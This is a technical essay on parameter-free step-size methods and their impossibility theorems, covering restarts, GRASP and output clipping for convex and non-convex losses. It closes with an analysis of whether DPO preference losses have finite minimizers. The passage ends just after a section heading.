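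The median run does better, because the median ignores the few runs that go badly wrong. The task is then a search with unreliable answers. Let the candidates for D be 1, e, e², up to ρ, about log ρ in total. Each gradient only indicates whether the minimum lies to the left or to the right, and it is wrong almost half the time. Finding the right one among n candidates takes evidence that grows with log n, and since n is about log ρ here, that is log log ρ. The bisection method comes close to this limit. However, the user must choose the confidence level in advance, and Carmon and Hinder show that a guarantee that held at every confidence level at once would again be worse by a logarithmic factor.

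The double-logarithmic limit applies to algorithms that compute one gradient per sample. In the proof, an informative sample has the loss |x − D|, so an algorithm that could inspect the whole function would find D immediately. Carmon and Hinder therefore left open whether the limit also holds for algorithms that may examine each sample's entire loss function. Lawrence and colleagues have since used the penalized fit described earlier to show that the limit does not hold for such algorithms.

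### The rare event

When D and G are both unknown, the price is no longer logarithmic. Carmon and Hinder prove this with two one-dimensional problems, which look like this for a run of T = 10,000 steps from x = 0:

- In problem A, every sample has the loss |x − 20,000|.
- In problem B, a sample has the loss |x − 20,000| with probability 0.9999, and the loss 20,000|x| with probability 0.0001.

In the general version, the common loss is α|x − ρ| and the rare loss is (2αT/λ)|x|, where α is at most 1 and λ depends on the confidence level. Here α and λ are both 1.

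The minimum of A is at 20,000. The average loss in B is 0.9999|x − 20,000| + 2|x|, and its minimum is at 0 because the second term is about twice as steep as the first.

A run on B misses the rare sample with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. When that happens, its data are identical to the data from A, so any algorithm has to give the same answer to both problems. The error is more than 10,000 on A if that answer is below 10,000, and more than 10,000 on B if it is above.

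Someone who knew D and G could guarantee a much smaller error, DG/√T. For A, D = 20,000 and G = 1, so this benchmark is 200. For B, G = 20,000 and the solution is within a distance of 1 from the start, so the benchmark is also 200. Every algorithm therefore does at least 50 times worse than the benchmark on one of the two problems. An algorithm that stays near the start fails on A. DoG, which lengthens its steps as long as the gradients keep pointing the same way, would travel to about 20,000 and fail on B.

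A longer run doesn't remove the difficulty in general, because for any T there is a pair of problems in which the rare sample is rarer and heavier. But the difficulty matters only when D and G are both very uncertain. If either range spans less than a factor of √T, which is 100 in this example, the lower bound, min(ρ, ℓ)/√T, is below 1, and existing methods come within logarithmic factors of the benchmark.

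Heavy-tailed noise makes the problem worse. The longest gradient in B has length 20,000, but the root mean square is only about 200. If G bounds only the root mean square, as it does in many analyses of heavy-tailed noise, the common loss can be |x − 200| instead of |x − 20,000|. The argument still gives a factor of 50, but now with D and G uncertain by a factor of only 200. Heavy tails do little harm when D and G are both known. Carmon and Hinder prove that SGD with clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, then achieves the same rate as it would with bounded gradients.

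A dataset in which a few examples carry great weight poses a similar problem, though the theorem does not cover it. Suppose that one pair in a preference dataset of 10,000 has twice as much weight as all the others together. A run that draws 10,000 pairs at random, with replacement, has the same 37 per cent chance of missing that pair. With three heavily weighted pairs, the chance of missing all of them is about 5 per cent. Until a heavy pair is drawn, a rule that sets the step size from past gradients uses only gradients from ordinary pairs, and it may move the model a long way in a direction that increases the loss on the heavy pair.

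The analogy is limited because a full pass through the dataset always includes the heavy pair, and the people who assigned its weight could supply that weight to the optimizer. An ordinary preference loss also gives no extra weight to a pair about a rare but serious harm, so the pair may matter a great deal to people and still have a gradient no larger than those of other pairs.

### Gradients alone, or losses as well

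In *How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?*, Attia and Koren identify more precisely what an algorithm needs if it receives only gradients. They distinguish G, the slope of the true loss, from σ, the size of the noise in the gradients. They construct two problems with the same known slope and with minima on opposite sides of the starting point. Between the minima, the problems differ only in a large noise term that appears with probability 1/T at each step. With probability at least 1/4, it never appears in a run of T steps. They conclude that the error must include a term of about Dσₘₐₓ/T, where σₘₐₓ is the largest noise the user considers possible.

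Their own method reaches this limit. It runs SGD inside a ball around the starting point, with step sizes like those of AdaGrad-Norm, and doubles the radius after every run that touches the edge. With high probability, a run strays no further than 2D plus half the radius. Once the radius is above 4D, that distance is less than the radius, so the run stays inside and the search ends. The final radius is at most 8D. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is

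D(G + σ)/√T + Dσₘₐₓ/T

The second term is harmless if σₘₐₓ is at most √T times the true noise, so over 10,000 steps the user's noise bound can be 100 times too high. If the bound is 10,000 times too high, the second term could be 100 times as large as the first.

If the algorithm can also evaluate the loss on samples, ordinary tuning is nearly enough. Attia and Koren run SGD several times at each step size in a doubling sequence, estimate the loss of every result on fresh samples, and return the result with the lowest estimate. This matches tuned SGD up to logarithmic factors, plus an extra error of about σ₀/√T, where σ₀ bounds the noise in a single loss value. The user doesn't need to know σ₀, but the extra error stays within the tuned rate only if σ₀ is no larger than about D(G + σ).

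Carmon and Hinder's impossibility result covers algorithms that can inspect every sample's whole loss function, so access to loss values is not enough to avoid it. Attia and Koren avoid it by assuming a finite bound σ₀, which excludes the rare event in problem B. The rare sample there has a loss of 400 million at x = 20,000, and its loss keeps growing further out, so no finite σ₀ exists.

Lawrence and colleagues object that the assumption fails even for logistic regression, whose loss has the same form as DPO's. They also give an example of how badly tuning can go without it. Each sample has the loss |x| or −x, and −x is very slightly less common. The true average loss has its minimum at 0 and rises gently as x increases. With 10,000 samples, −x is in the majority about 45 per cent of the time, and the sample average then decreases without bound as x increases. In about one case in five,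 this happens in both the training set and the validation set. The run with the largest learning rate then tends to travel furthest and score best on validation, and the larger the learning rates tried, the worse that run's true loss.

One proposal is a more careful selection rule. It calculates how far each candidate's validation loss could be from its true loss, relative to a trusted baseline model, and picks the best candidate from those it classes as safe. When G is known, this reduces the penalty for not knowing D from a factor proportional to ρ to a double-logarithmic factor.

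The obstacle is smaller when the goal is only to minimize the average loss on a fixed dataset, because a full pass over the data gives the exact loss of any candidate. Attia and Koren's argument then works with no selection error, but it requires one extra pass per candidate. The rare-event problem returns when the goal is a low loss on new data, because a full pass can't account for examples missing from the dataset.

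### A radius that someone states

The 2024 impossibility theorems do not apply when gradients are exact. Khaled and Jin list several methods that are tuning-free in that setting on an unbounded domain, including bisection and a version of T-DoG. Their impossibility proof for noisy gradients covers both smooth and Lipschitz losses. It too uses two problems that, with constant probability, produce the same gradients throughout a run.

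A bounded domain removes the impossibility, and problems A and B show why. Suppose the user specifies that the solution must lie within 10 of the start, and the algorithm never leaves that region. If the rare sample does not appear, the algorithm can follow the gradients to x = 10, which is the best point in the region for A but a mistake for B. Because the algorithm can go no farther, the resulting error on B is only about 10. This is well below the benchmark for B, which is now 4,000 because the theorem uses the diameter of the region, 20, as its distance, and G is 20,000.

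The person who sets the radius supplies information that the theory otherwise lacks. They don't need to know the exact distance to the solution, but the guarantee compares the result only with the best point inside the region they choose. In A, the true minimum is at 20,000, and the algorithm never gets near it. A radius ten times larger makes the error bound ten times larger, even if the solution is close to the start. In preference training, such a radius would limit how far the model's weights could move from those of the reference model. In the theorem, the radius is a fact about the problem, but the person who sets it could also be expressing a preference about how far the model should move.

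### Noise that reveals its own size

Khaled and Jin also found a condition on the noise that makes an unbounded domain manageable. Let σ² now be the variance of the noise in the gradients, and let R be a bound on its size. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as

K = σ/R

The name is slightly misleading, since both quantities describe the noise. K is at most 1. If it is close to 1, the typical noise is about as large as the largest noise, so an algorithm can estimate R from the gradients it receives. This is true of Gaussian noise spread evenly over many dimensions, and of noise of fixed length that points either way along a line with equal probability.

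For problem B, σ is about 200 and R is about 20,000, so K is only 0.01. Nearly all the variance comes from an event that may never occur during a run.

If K is not too small, Khaled and Jin's method computes several gradients at every step, estimates the noise from how much they differ, and uses this estimate in T-DoG instead of a user-supplied bound. For benign noise, the number of gradients per step only needs to grow logarithmically with the number of steps and the number of weights. Their condition implies that it otherwise grows like 1/K⁴. With K = 0.01, that is a factor of 100 million, so the method is useless for B.

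The user still has to supply a constant that depends on K, because the theorem requires K² to exceed the estimation error by a margin. For the benign examples, a margin of ½ is enough. The user therefore no longer needs to know how large the noise is, but has to trust that its largest values are not much larger than its typical ones. The user cannot confirm this from the gradients of a run, because rare large values may not have occurred in it.

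### Search ranges without prior knowledge

Attia and Koren's search over step sizes needs a range that contains the right step size. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues, including Attia and Koren, removed this requirement with a method called GRASP. For convex losses, GRASP searches over distances instead of step sizes and calculates the upper end of the range itself.

The calculation uses the guarantee that comes from doing nothing. By convexity, the loss at the start exceeds the minimum by at most ‖∇f(w₀)‖D. For an L-smooth loss with exact gradients, the best methods guarantee an error of about LD²/T². The second bound grows with the square of D, so for a large enough D it is worse than the first, and the starting point already meets the target. GRASP therefore doesn't need to search beyond

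Dₘₐₓ = ‖∇f(w₀)‖ T²/L′

where L′ is any small positive number. The user also chooses a smallest distance d′ for the start of the search. Neither number has to satisfy a condition that depends on the unknown constants. If L′ is larger than the true L, or d′ is larger than the true D, the guarantee holds with the larger value instead.

GRASP then tries distances that double from d′ to Dₘₐₓ. It runs the UniXGrad algorithm within each distance and selects whichever has the lowest estimated loss among the results and the starting point. Shorter distances get more of the budget, in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

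Not knowing the problem's parameters in advance adds a logarithmic factor, which can be substantial for a short run. Suppose that the gradient at the start has length 1, T is 10,000, L′ is 0.01 and d′ is one millionth. Then Dₘₐₓ is 10 billion, and GRASP needs 54 runs. Half the budget goes to training, and the other half to estimates at the starting point and comparisons among candidates. The first run gets about 1,000 steps. If the true distance is 1, the twentieth run has the matching radius, and it gets about 50 steps.

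In 2024, Attia and Koren asked whether a parameter-free method could achieve acceleration, the faster rate of 1/T² that the best methods reach on smooth convex losses without noise. GRASP achieves it up to logarithmic factors, and noise adds the usual term that shrinks like 1/√T. A second version also adapts to losses that are less smooth. It needs a known lower bound on the loss, which can be zero for cross-entropy and other losses that can't be negative.

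GRASP is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it evaluates the loss and assumes that the noise in those values is bounded. In the worst case, the selection step adds an error of roughly σ₀/√T, times a logarithmic factor. Zhao and colleagues show that this error is smaller if the loss values become less noisy near the minimum, as can happen with a model large enough to fit all its data. The user never has to enter σ₀, so GRASP is fully parameter-free in its inputs. But the user may never learn σ₀, and without it can't calculate how large the final error might be.

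### Clipping the outputs of the trained model

Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder (2026) show in *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* how to avoid the polynomial price of adaptivity without requiring a radius or benign noise. They assume that the loss on each example combines a model, which turns weights and an input into an output, with a loss function that scores the output. Most machine learning has this structure, but the 2024 theorems treat the loss as a single function of the weights.

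Rare examples cause the trouble, so the method intervenes when one arrives. It trains candidates with many different settings and compares each one's outputs with the starting model's. For each candidate, it picks possible limits c from the largest differences on a validation set, using 18 limits when the allowed chance of failure is 5 per cent. It then uses the selection rule from Lawrence and colleagues to choose a candidate and a limit together. In use, whenever the trained model's output is further than c from the starting model's output, the method replaces it with one within c of the starting model's output.

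We can write problem B in this form. On a common example, the output is x and the loss is |x − 20,000|. On the rare example, the output is 20,000x and the loss is |20,000x|. A run that misses the rare example ends at x = 20,000, where every output on its validation set differs from the starting model's by 20,000, so the limit becomes 20,000.

If the rare example arrives later, the unclipped output is 400 million, which contributes 40,000 to the average loss. Clipping reduces the output to 20,000 and the contribution to 2, so the clipped model's average loss is 2, while the best any single value of x can achieve is about 19,998. The method avoids the impossibility theorem by returning weights together with a rule for overriding them, which the theorem does not allow.

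Kreisler and colleagues prove that their method matches the benchmark up to logarithmic factors in the uncertainty about both D and G. Some of the 2024 lower bounds still apply to losses with this structure, and the theory requires a convex objective. If the starting point is the reference model, c limits how far the outputs drift but not how far the weights move. This limit is set from the validation data, so it is loose for a candidate that already differs greatly from the reference on ordinary examples. Clipping compares the two models' outputs on every input, so whoever deploys the trained model has to keep running the starting model beside it.

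## What is left of the guarantee when the loss is not convex

Every guarantee so far requires a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. One reason is that the network multiplies the weights of different layers together. For example, a model with two weights, u and v, might output uv and have the loss (uv − 1)². This loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), and a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

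The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, although much better weights exist. A point where the gradient is zero or nearly zero is called a stationary point. On a convex loss, such a point is also a good solution, because the excess loss is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the minimizer. Without convexity, this bound can fail. Finding the lowest point of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general (Okazaki, Yagishita and Hino, 2026, *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L_0, L_1)-smooth Problems*), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Theorists therefore prove a weaker guarantee, that the algorithm will find weights w with ‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ ε, however high the loss is there.

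### The rate of tuned SGD

The rate of SGD now depends on three constants. L is the smoothness of the loss, Δ = f(w₀) − f⋆ is the initial gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradients. If η is at most 1/L, then on average one step changes the loss by at most

−(η/2)‖∇f(wₜ)‖² + η²Lσ²/2

The loss cannot fall by more than Δ in total. Adding up T steps and rearranging gives

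average of ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηLσ²

As in the convex case, one term punishes short steps and the other punishes long ones. The best η is the smaller of 1/L and √(2Δ/L)/(σ√T). With constants left out, the average squared gradient is then at most

LΔ/T + σ√(LΔ/T)

For L = σ = 1, Δ = 0.69 and 10,000 steps, the full bound is about 0.024, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.15. Halving that length takes about 16 times as many steps.

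The distance D no longer appears in the formula, and Δ is easier to bound. The DPO loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and can't fall below zero, so Δ is at most log 2 wherever the solution is. L and σ are still unknown.

The best step size still depends on a length, but that length is now √(2Δ/L), the shortest distance at which a minimum of an L-smooth loss could lie. For a quadratic loss with curvature L, this is exactly the distance to the minimum. For other L-smooth losses with a minimum, the distance can be far larger.

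AdaGrad-type methods need this length too, because their constant α should be about √(2Δ/L) when noise dominates. In *How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?*, Attia and Koren point out that the known guarantees for these methods require close knowledge of Δ/L. Without it, the error grows polynomially instead of logarithmically.

### Restarts with doubled step sizes

In 2024, Attia and Koren and, independently, Khaled and Jin found that a plain search over step sizes does better. It matches tuned SGD's high-probability rate up to logarithmic factors, given only loose ranges for the constants. Theorists had spent years analysing adaptive methods for this problem, and their guarantees were weaker. The two versions of the search differ in detail, but both follow this outline:

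1. Convert the ranges for L, Δ and the noise into a smallest and a largest plausible step size, and list every doubling between them.
2. Divide the budget equally among the step sizes.
3. For each step size, go back to the original starting point and run SGD.
4. Pick a few of the weights visited in each run at random.
5. Estimate the gradient at each of these candidates by averaging fresh noisy gradients.
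6. Return the candidate with the smallest estimate.

One of the step sizes in the list is within a factor of two of the best, which is close enough.

The random picks are necessary because the SGD bound covers the average squared gradient along the run, not the gradient at any particular point. At least half of the visited points have a squared gradient no larger than twice that average, so the chance that seven random picks all miss that half is less than 1 per cent. Averaging the weights, as in the convex case, is not a reliable alternative, because the average of two perfect solutions in the example above has a loss of 1.

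The logarithmic factors can be large in practice. If the plausible step sizes span a factor of 10,000, the search needs 14 runs of SGD. If each run produces seven candidates, and checking a candidate takes as many gradients as the run itself, the whole search uses 14 × 8 = 112 times as many gradients as a single run. A budget of a million gradients then allows about 8,900 steps per run.

A simple search works here, although the same idea fails for convex losses with noisy gradients alone. Khaled and Jin suggest that the difference lies in how hard it is to compare two candidates. In the convex problem, the algorithm has to determine which candidate has the lower loss, and it can't infer that from gradients without some control over the distance between the candidates. The guarantee here is weaker, so the algorithm only has to determine which candidate has the smaller gradient, and it can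 estimate the size of each gradient directly.

The rare-event example from the previous section shows how weak the guarantee can be. Suppose we smooth out the corners of problem B, whose largest gradient noise is about 20,000. Over 10,000 steps, the error from comparing gradients allows a squared gradient of about 20,000²/10,000, or a gradient of length 200. The slope of problem B between its minimum and x = 20,000 is only about 1, so even a run that misses the rare sample and ends near 20,000 satisfies the guarantee.

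### The rate that no algorithm can match

The searches match a slightly weaker rate than the one derived above. The derivation gave an average over runs, with the variance σ² in the bound. Khaled and Jin compare it with the best-known rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which is, with constants left out,

LΔ/T + R√(LΔ/T) + R² log(1/δ)/T

where R bounds the size of the noise. They call an algorithm weakly tuning-free if it matches this rate up to logarithms. Their own restart method does so. An algorithm would be strongly tuning-free if, with high probability, it matched the stronger rate, which has σ in place of R and no third term. They prove that no algorithm can do this when it receives only ranges for the constants. Whether the weaker rate is the best possible, even for perfectly tuned SGD, is an open question.

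The term R²/T is about the squared error that remains after averaging T noisy gradients, so it is natural for comparing candidates to add an error of this size. If σ and R are similar, the term matters only when R/√T is larger than about √(LΔ). With L = 1, Δ = 0.69 and T = 10,000, R would have to exceed 83. Smoothness limits the initial gradient norm to 1.2 here, so at that noise level, averaging all 10,000 gradients would barely be enough to detect the gradient. The gap between the two rates therefore matters little for most runs.

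### Methods since 2024

The restart search still needs a range that contains the right step size. GRASP-NC, the non-convex version of the GRASP method, computes the range itself. Zhao and colleagues spend a quarter of the budget on estimating the gradient ĝ at the starting point. As in the convex version, the user supplies two small positive numbers, here L′ and Δ′, and the method ignores values of the constants for which the starting point would already meet the target. For L, the limit is

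Lₘₐₓ = ‖ĝ‖²T/Δ′

Similar formulas limit Δ and the noise. Half the budget then goes to SGD runs whose step size doubles from one run to the next, and the last quarter goes to comparing the results.

With ‖ĝ‖ = 1, T = 10,000, L′ = Δ′ = 0.01 and an allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, GRASP-NC makes 31 runs of 161 steps and checks each of its 155 candidates with 16 gradients. The starting point is also a candidate, so in fine-tuning GRASP-NC could return the reference model unchanged and still satisfy its theorem, although Zhao and colleagues expect this to be rare.

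They tested a simplified version on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with a budget of 10,000 steps. The norm of its final gradient was 11 to 23 per cent larger than that of SGD with a finely tuned step size and the whole budget. That is a modest gap for a method used without tuning, but they compared gradients rather than accuracy and did not test a language model.

Other recent methods converge faster or need fewer assumptions about curvature, but they require exact gradients. The simplest is AdaPGNC, which Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Simple Adaptive Proximal Gradient Method for Nonconvex Optimization*. It estimates the curvature from the last two gradients and checks whether the last two points satisfy the convexity inequality. If they do, the next step size can be as large as one over the estimated curvature; otherwise, the method uses a more conservative step size. It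 needs one gradient per step and no repeated trials. However, the step size can never exceed a fixed multiple of the user's initial step size, so starting with one that is much too small slows the whole run.

*A Parameter-Free First-Order Algorithm for Non-Convex Optimization with Õ(ε^{-5/3}) Global Rate* (Xiong, Jerad and Cartis, 2026) presents PF-AGD, which begins by treating the loss as convex. It adds a small quadratic penalty around the current point and takes accelerated steps, which use momentum and are much faster on convex functions. If progress is slower than convexity would ensure, the method searches its past positions for two points that violate the convexity inequality. The loss curves downwards along the line through them, and moving along that line usually lowers the loss. If the loss doesn't fall enough, PF-AGD raises its estimate of how sharply the curvature can vary. For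 ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about 100,000 gradients, compared with a million for gradient descent.

Okazaki and colleagues let the limit on curvature grow with the size of the gradient, as L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖, instead of assuming that one number L limits it everywhere. The function eˣ satisfies this condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1, although no fixed L works for it. They cite earlier reports of the same pattern in Transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their method, NGM-RA, keeps a region of plausible pairs (L₀, L₁) and takes the longest step that at least one pair in the region allows. If the curvature along the step is too high, the method rejects the step and removes the pairs whose limits were too low.

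| Method | Gradients | Number needed for a gradient of length ε, without constants or logarithms | Inputs besides the start and the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted SGD | Noisy | LΔ/ε² + LΔσ²/ε⁴ | Ranges for L, Δ and the noise; failure probability |
| GRASP-NC | Noisy | The same | Two small positive numbers; failure probability |
| AdaPGNC | Exact | 1/ε² | First step size; a limit on its growth |
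| PF-AGD | Exact | 1/ε^(5/3) | ε; first guesses for the curvature constants |
| NGM-RA | Exact | L₀Δ/ε² + L₁Δ/ε | Limits on the region of pairs |

Computing an exact gradient takes a full pass over the training data, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this currently rules out neural networks of modern size.

A different line of work extends the theory behind coin betting to non-convex losses. Coin betting is an online learning algorithm, which makes a choice in each round, learns the penalty afterwards, and keeps its total penalty close to that of the best fixed choice. Online-to-non-convex conversion uses such an algorithm to choose the updates instead of the weights. In each round the learner picks an update no longer than some limit b, and its penalty is the inner product of that update with a gradient measured halfway along it. This penalty is approximately the change in the loss.

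Over a block of rounds, the best fixed update points against the sum of the gradients, and the larger that sum is, the more this update would have lowered the loss. A learner with low regret lowers the loss nearly as much. But the loss can fall by at most Δ in total, so the sum must be small in most blocks. If b is small, the points in a block are close together, and their average gradient is close to the gradient at their average position.

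*Improving Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion for Smooth Optimization via Double Optimism* (Patitucci, Jiang and Mokhtari, 2025) uses this conversion to build one algorithm for both exact and noisy gradients. When the curvature changes smoothly, the algorithm needs about 1/ε^1.75 + σ²/ε^3.5 gradients. For ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, that is about 10 million, compared with 100 million for SGD. The conversion alone doesn't remove the unknown constants, because the best b in its bound depends on Δ and on how fast the curvature changes. Also, b limits the size of each update, not the total distance from the start.

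### Two minima with the same certificate

A loss with two valleys makes the missing limit on distance concrete. Let the run start at x = 0, and let the slope of the loss be

- x − 1 up to x = 2,
- 3 − x between x = 2 and x = 3.1,
- (x − 23)/199 from x = 3.1 onwards.

The loss is 0.5 at the start and zero at both minima, x = 1 and x = 23, so Δ = 0.5. The hill between them peaks at x = 3, where the loss is 1. The curvature never exceeds 1 in size, so L = 1.

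With exact gradients and η = 0.5, gradient descent moves to 0.5, then 0.75, and converges to 1. With η = 4, its first step lands at x = 4, beyond the hill, and it then descends to 23. A restart search whose range includes both step sizes finds both endpoints. The gradient is practically zero at each, so the same certificate applies to both. The search compares only estimated gradients, so noise may determine which endpoint it returns. The proof relies on a step size of at most ½, which leads to the minimum at 1 here, but the search may return the result of a different run.

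The far minimum could also be much further away. If the slope just beyond the hill is −0.01 instead of −0.1, and the far valley is stretched so that the loss still reaches zero, the minimum is at 203. With a slope of −0.001, it is at 2,003. L, Δ and the noise stay the same, so no formula using only these three constants can limit the distance. The number of steps gives a loose limit. With exact gradients and η at most 1/L, a run can move no further than √(2ηTΔ). For η = 0.5 and 10,000 steps this is 71, although the minimum that this run reaches is only 1 away.

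Suppose that x = 0 is the reference model. The models at 1 and 23 fit the preference pairs equally well, but the model at 23 is 23 times as far from the reference in weight space, and the two may behave very differently on prompts outside the dataset. Someone who always uses a low learning rate gets the nearer model without trying, but someone who uses an automatic method may not. DoG with a first move of 0.01 stops at 1, but with a first move of 4 it ends at 23. The first move can therefore determine which model the run produces, whereas on a convex loss it mainly affects how long the run takes.

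### Near-convexity around a pretrained model

The best reply is that fine-tuning starts from the good weights found in pretraining, and near them the loss may behave almost as if it were convex. There are two ways to make this precise.

The argument from linearized training assumes that the weights move so little that the model's outputs change almost in proportion to the movement. Many loss functions, including the logistic function in DPO, are convex in the outputs, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. The curvature of the loss in the weights has one part that comes from the loss function and can't be negative, and another that comes from the curvature of the outputs and can be. The second part is multiplied by the slope of the loss function, which shrinks as the model fits the data.

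The two-weight loss (uv − 1)² behaves roughly this way. Its curvature is positive in every direction at (0.9, 0.9), a start close to the solution (1, 1), but strongly negative in one direction at (0, 0). The curvature is also slightly negative in one direction at (1.1, 1.1), just past the solution, so the loss is only nearly convex near the solution.

Gradient domination is a weaker condition that does not require convexity. It holds if, for some μ > 0,

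‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f⋆)

Under this condition every stationary point is a global minimum, and a small gradient guarantees a low loss. If μ = 0.1, a gradient of length 0.01 means an excess loss of at most 0.0005. The condition also restores a limit on distance, since gradient descent with very small steps travels at most √(2Δ/μ). In the near valley of the two-minima loss, μ is 1 and the limit is 1, which is the true distance. The condition does not hold over the whole loss, because the slope is zero at the top of the hill.

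Some evidence suggests that the loss is close to convex in practice. Xiong and colleagues report that PF-AGD rarely had to exploit negative curvature, and they conclude that the loss may be "effectively convex" along much of the path. Earlier experiments with a related algorithm suggested the same. But the largest neural network Xiong and colleagues tested had only 12,074 weights, started from random values and classified handwritten digits. PF-AGD also checks for violations of convexity only when progress is slow, and its quadratic penalty hides mild ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about a pretrained language model with billions of weights.

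The DoG experiments on language models are consistent with one premise of the linearization argument, that the parameters move only a little, though some of the experiments needed a shorter first move. They don't establish that the loss is nearly convex between the start and the solution. The experiments with these newer methods don't provide direct evidence against near-convexity either. Okazaki and colleagues warn that NGM-RA might get stuck at undesirable stationary points when it trains neural networks, because it never accepts a step that raises the loss, but they tested it only on regression and signal recovery.

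A more direct test would apply the convexity check from AdaPGNC to a preference-training run and record how often successive points violate the inequality. Using the same large batch for both points would keep noise from causing false alarms. Few violations would support near-convexity along the path the run took, but not in other directions.

Even strong evidence of this kind would justify the guarantee only for a model that stays in the neighbourhood. A person can keep it there with a low learning rate and a short run. A method that lengthens its own steps might move the model out, as happens in the run with η = 4, and nothing in its calculation indicates where the neighbourhood ends. The near-convexity argument therefore needs a separate limit on movement to support automatic step sizes. Even with a convex loss, the original guarantee also requires a minimum at a finite distance.

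## Whether preference objectives meet the theory's assumptions

A convex loss can keep falling forever without reaching a minimum. DPO's loss does this on any pair whose labels all favour the same answer, and preference datasets usually contain only one or a few labels per pair.

### The best margin for one comparison

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B, and suppose that a share p of raters prefers A. The loss depends on the model only through the log-ratio margin

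m = log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

The margin is zero for the reference model and grows as the model becomes more likely to give A rather than B. Averaged over raters, the DPO loss is

−p log σ(βm) − (1−p) log σ(−βm)

Its derivative is β(σ(βm) − p), so the loss is lowest where the predicted preference σ(βm) equals the true share p. That happens at

m⋆ = log(p/(1−p))/β

With β = 0.1, the best margin is about 22 nats if 90 per cent of raters prefer A, and 46 nats if 99 per cent do. If A and B start out equally likely, even a 22-nat margin means the best model makes A about 3.5 billion times as likely as B.

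At p = 1 the loss is log(1 + e^(−βm)), which keeps falling toward zero as the margin m grows but never reaches zero, so the best margin is infinite. A language model with finite weights gives every answer a positive probability, so its margin is always finite. The loss therefore has no minimizer, and the distance D to the nearest minimizer does not exist.

Small samples of raters are often unanimous, even though raters as a whole rarely are. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pair of responses where the true share of raters who prefer one over the other is 0.8. The best margin for that pair is 14 nats. Three raters would all agree 52 per cent of the time, and a single rater's label is always unanimous, so the best margin estimated from the data would often be infinite.

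Even with a large β, minimizing the DPO loss can require infinite margins. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if no answer occurs in more than one pair and the model has a separate weight for each answer, the loss approaches its lowest value only as every margin goes to infinity, whatever β is. A larger β can slow the growth of the margins but does not limit how large they become. The closed-form solution from the first section still holds, but it divides the reward difference by β, and here the reward difference is infinite.

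### An estimate with nothing to settle on

A model whose only weight is the margin itself, trained on one label with β = 0.1, shows how this affects an automatic step size. The table compares the margins, in nats, under DoG with a first move of 0.1 and under gradient descent with two fixed learning rates.

| Steps | DoG | η = 1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 4.4 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 22 | 0.5 |
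| 10,000 | 108 | 46 | 4.4 |

None of the three runs settles. With a fixed learning rate, the choice of rate and number of steps in effect determines the final margin. DoG estimates D from the distance it has already moved, and this loss has no finite minimizer, so the estimate keeps growing and the step size climbs past 500. On |x − 10|, by contrast, the estimate stopped at 11.63.

The estimate grows slowly because the gradient shrinks as the margin increases. Multiplying the number of steps by ten adds only about 26 to 31 nats. In a real network, the same weight change could move the margin much more or much less, so these figures show the pattern but not the size of the effect.

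### When the minimum is finite after all

The loss has no minimum only if the model can keep improving on some pairs forever without getting worse on others. Conflicting labels prevent this. If two raters label the same pair in opposite ways, the best margin for that pair is zero. If three answers beat one another in a cycle, the best margins are all zero and the reference model is already optimal.

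*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a bigger model cannot fit such a cycle. DPO gives each answer a score and predicts preferences from differences in scores, and the differences around any three answers must add up to zero. So preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model can satisfy the finite-minimum premise, while a small set of perfectly consistent labels violates it.

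A model with few weights may also be unable to fit every label at once, which can keep the minimum finite. This is unlikely to happen with a language model because, as Fisch and colleagues point out, such models can have billions of weights, far more than there are preference pairs.

Whether D is finite can also depend on the number of passes through the data. Wills and colleagues study the average loss over all possible pairs and raters, assuming that no preference is unanimous and that the log-odds have a finite mean square. During a first pass through randomly drawn pairs, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that average loss. This loss can have a finite minimizer even though each pair in the dataset has only one label, because raters disagree about similar pairs. From the second pass on, the gradients are those of the loss on the dataset itself, where the model can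 fit each label separately, so there may be no finite D.

### What the bounds promise without a minimizer

Defenders of the theory can reply that some of its guarantees never needed a minimizer. The coin-betting bound holds against every fixed comparison point u. Up to logarithmic factors, it gives

average loss ≤ f(u) + |u|G/√T

In the one-weight example, G is 0.1. For a run of 10,000 steps, the best comparison point is a margin of 46 nats, where the loss is 0.01 and the second term is 0.046, so the bound is 0.056. For a million steps, the best comparison point is a margin of 69 nats and the bound is 0.008.

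This is a good reply about the loss, because the method still gets close to the lowest possible loss without a learning rate. But the comparison point moves outwards as the run gets longer, and the bound doesn't constrain where the weights end up.

When D is infinite, results stated in terms of it become undefined or trivially true. The ideal learning rate D/(G√T) is undefined, and T-DoG's guarantee of staying within 3D of the start no longer limits how far it can move. D-Adaptation's estimate is still a lower bound on D, but so is any finite number. The method also requires an initial guess below D. Nobody could check this when D was finite, but now every guess satisfies it. The weaker guarantee of a small gradient on non-convex losses still holds because it doesn't depend on D.

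Wills and colleagues use DPO loss to bound preference accuracy, which they measure as how often the model, compared with the reference, has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), so a model with an excess loss of 0.02 is at most 20 percentage points below the best accuracy.

### Where DPO is convex

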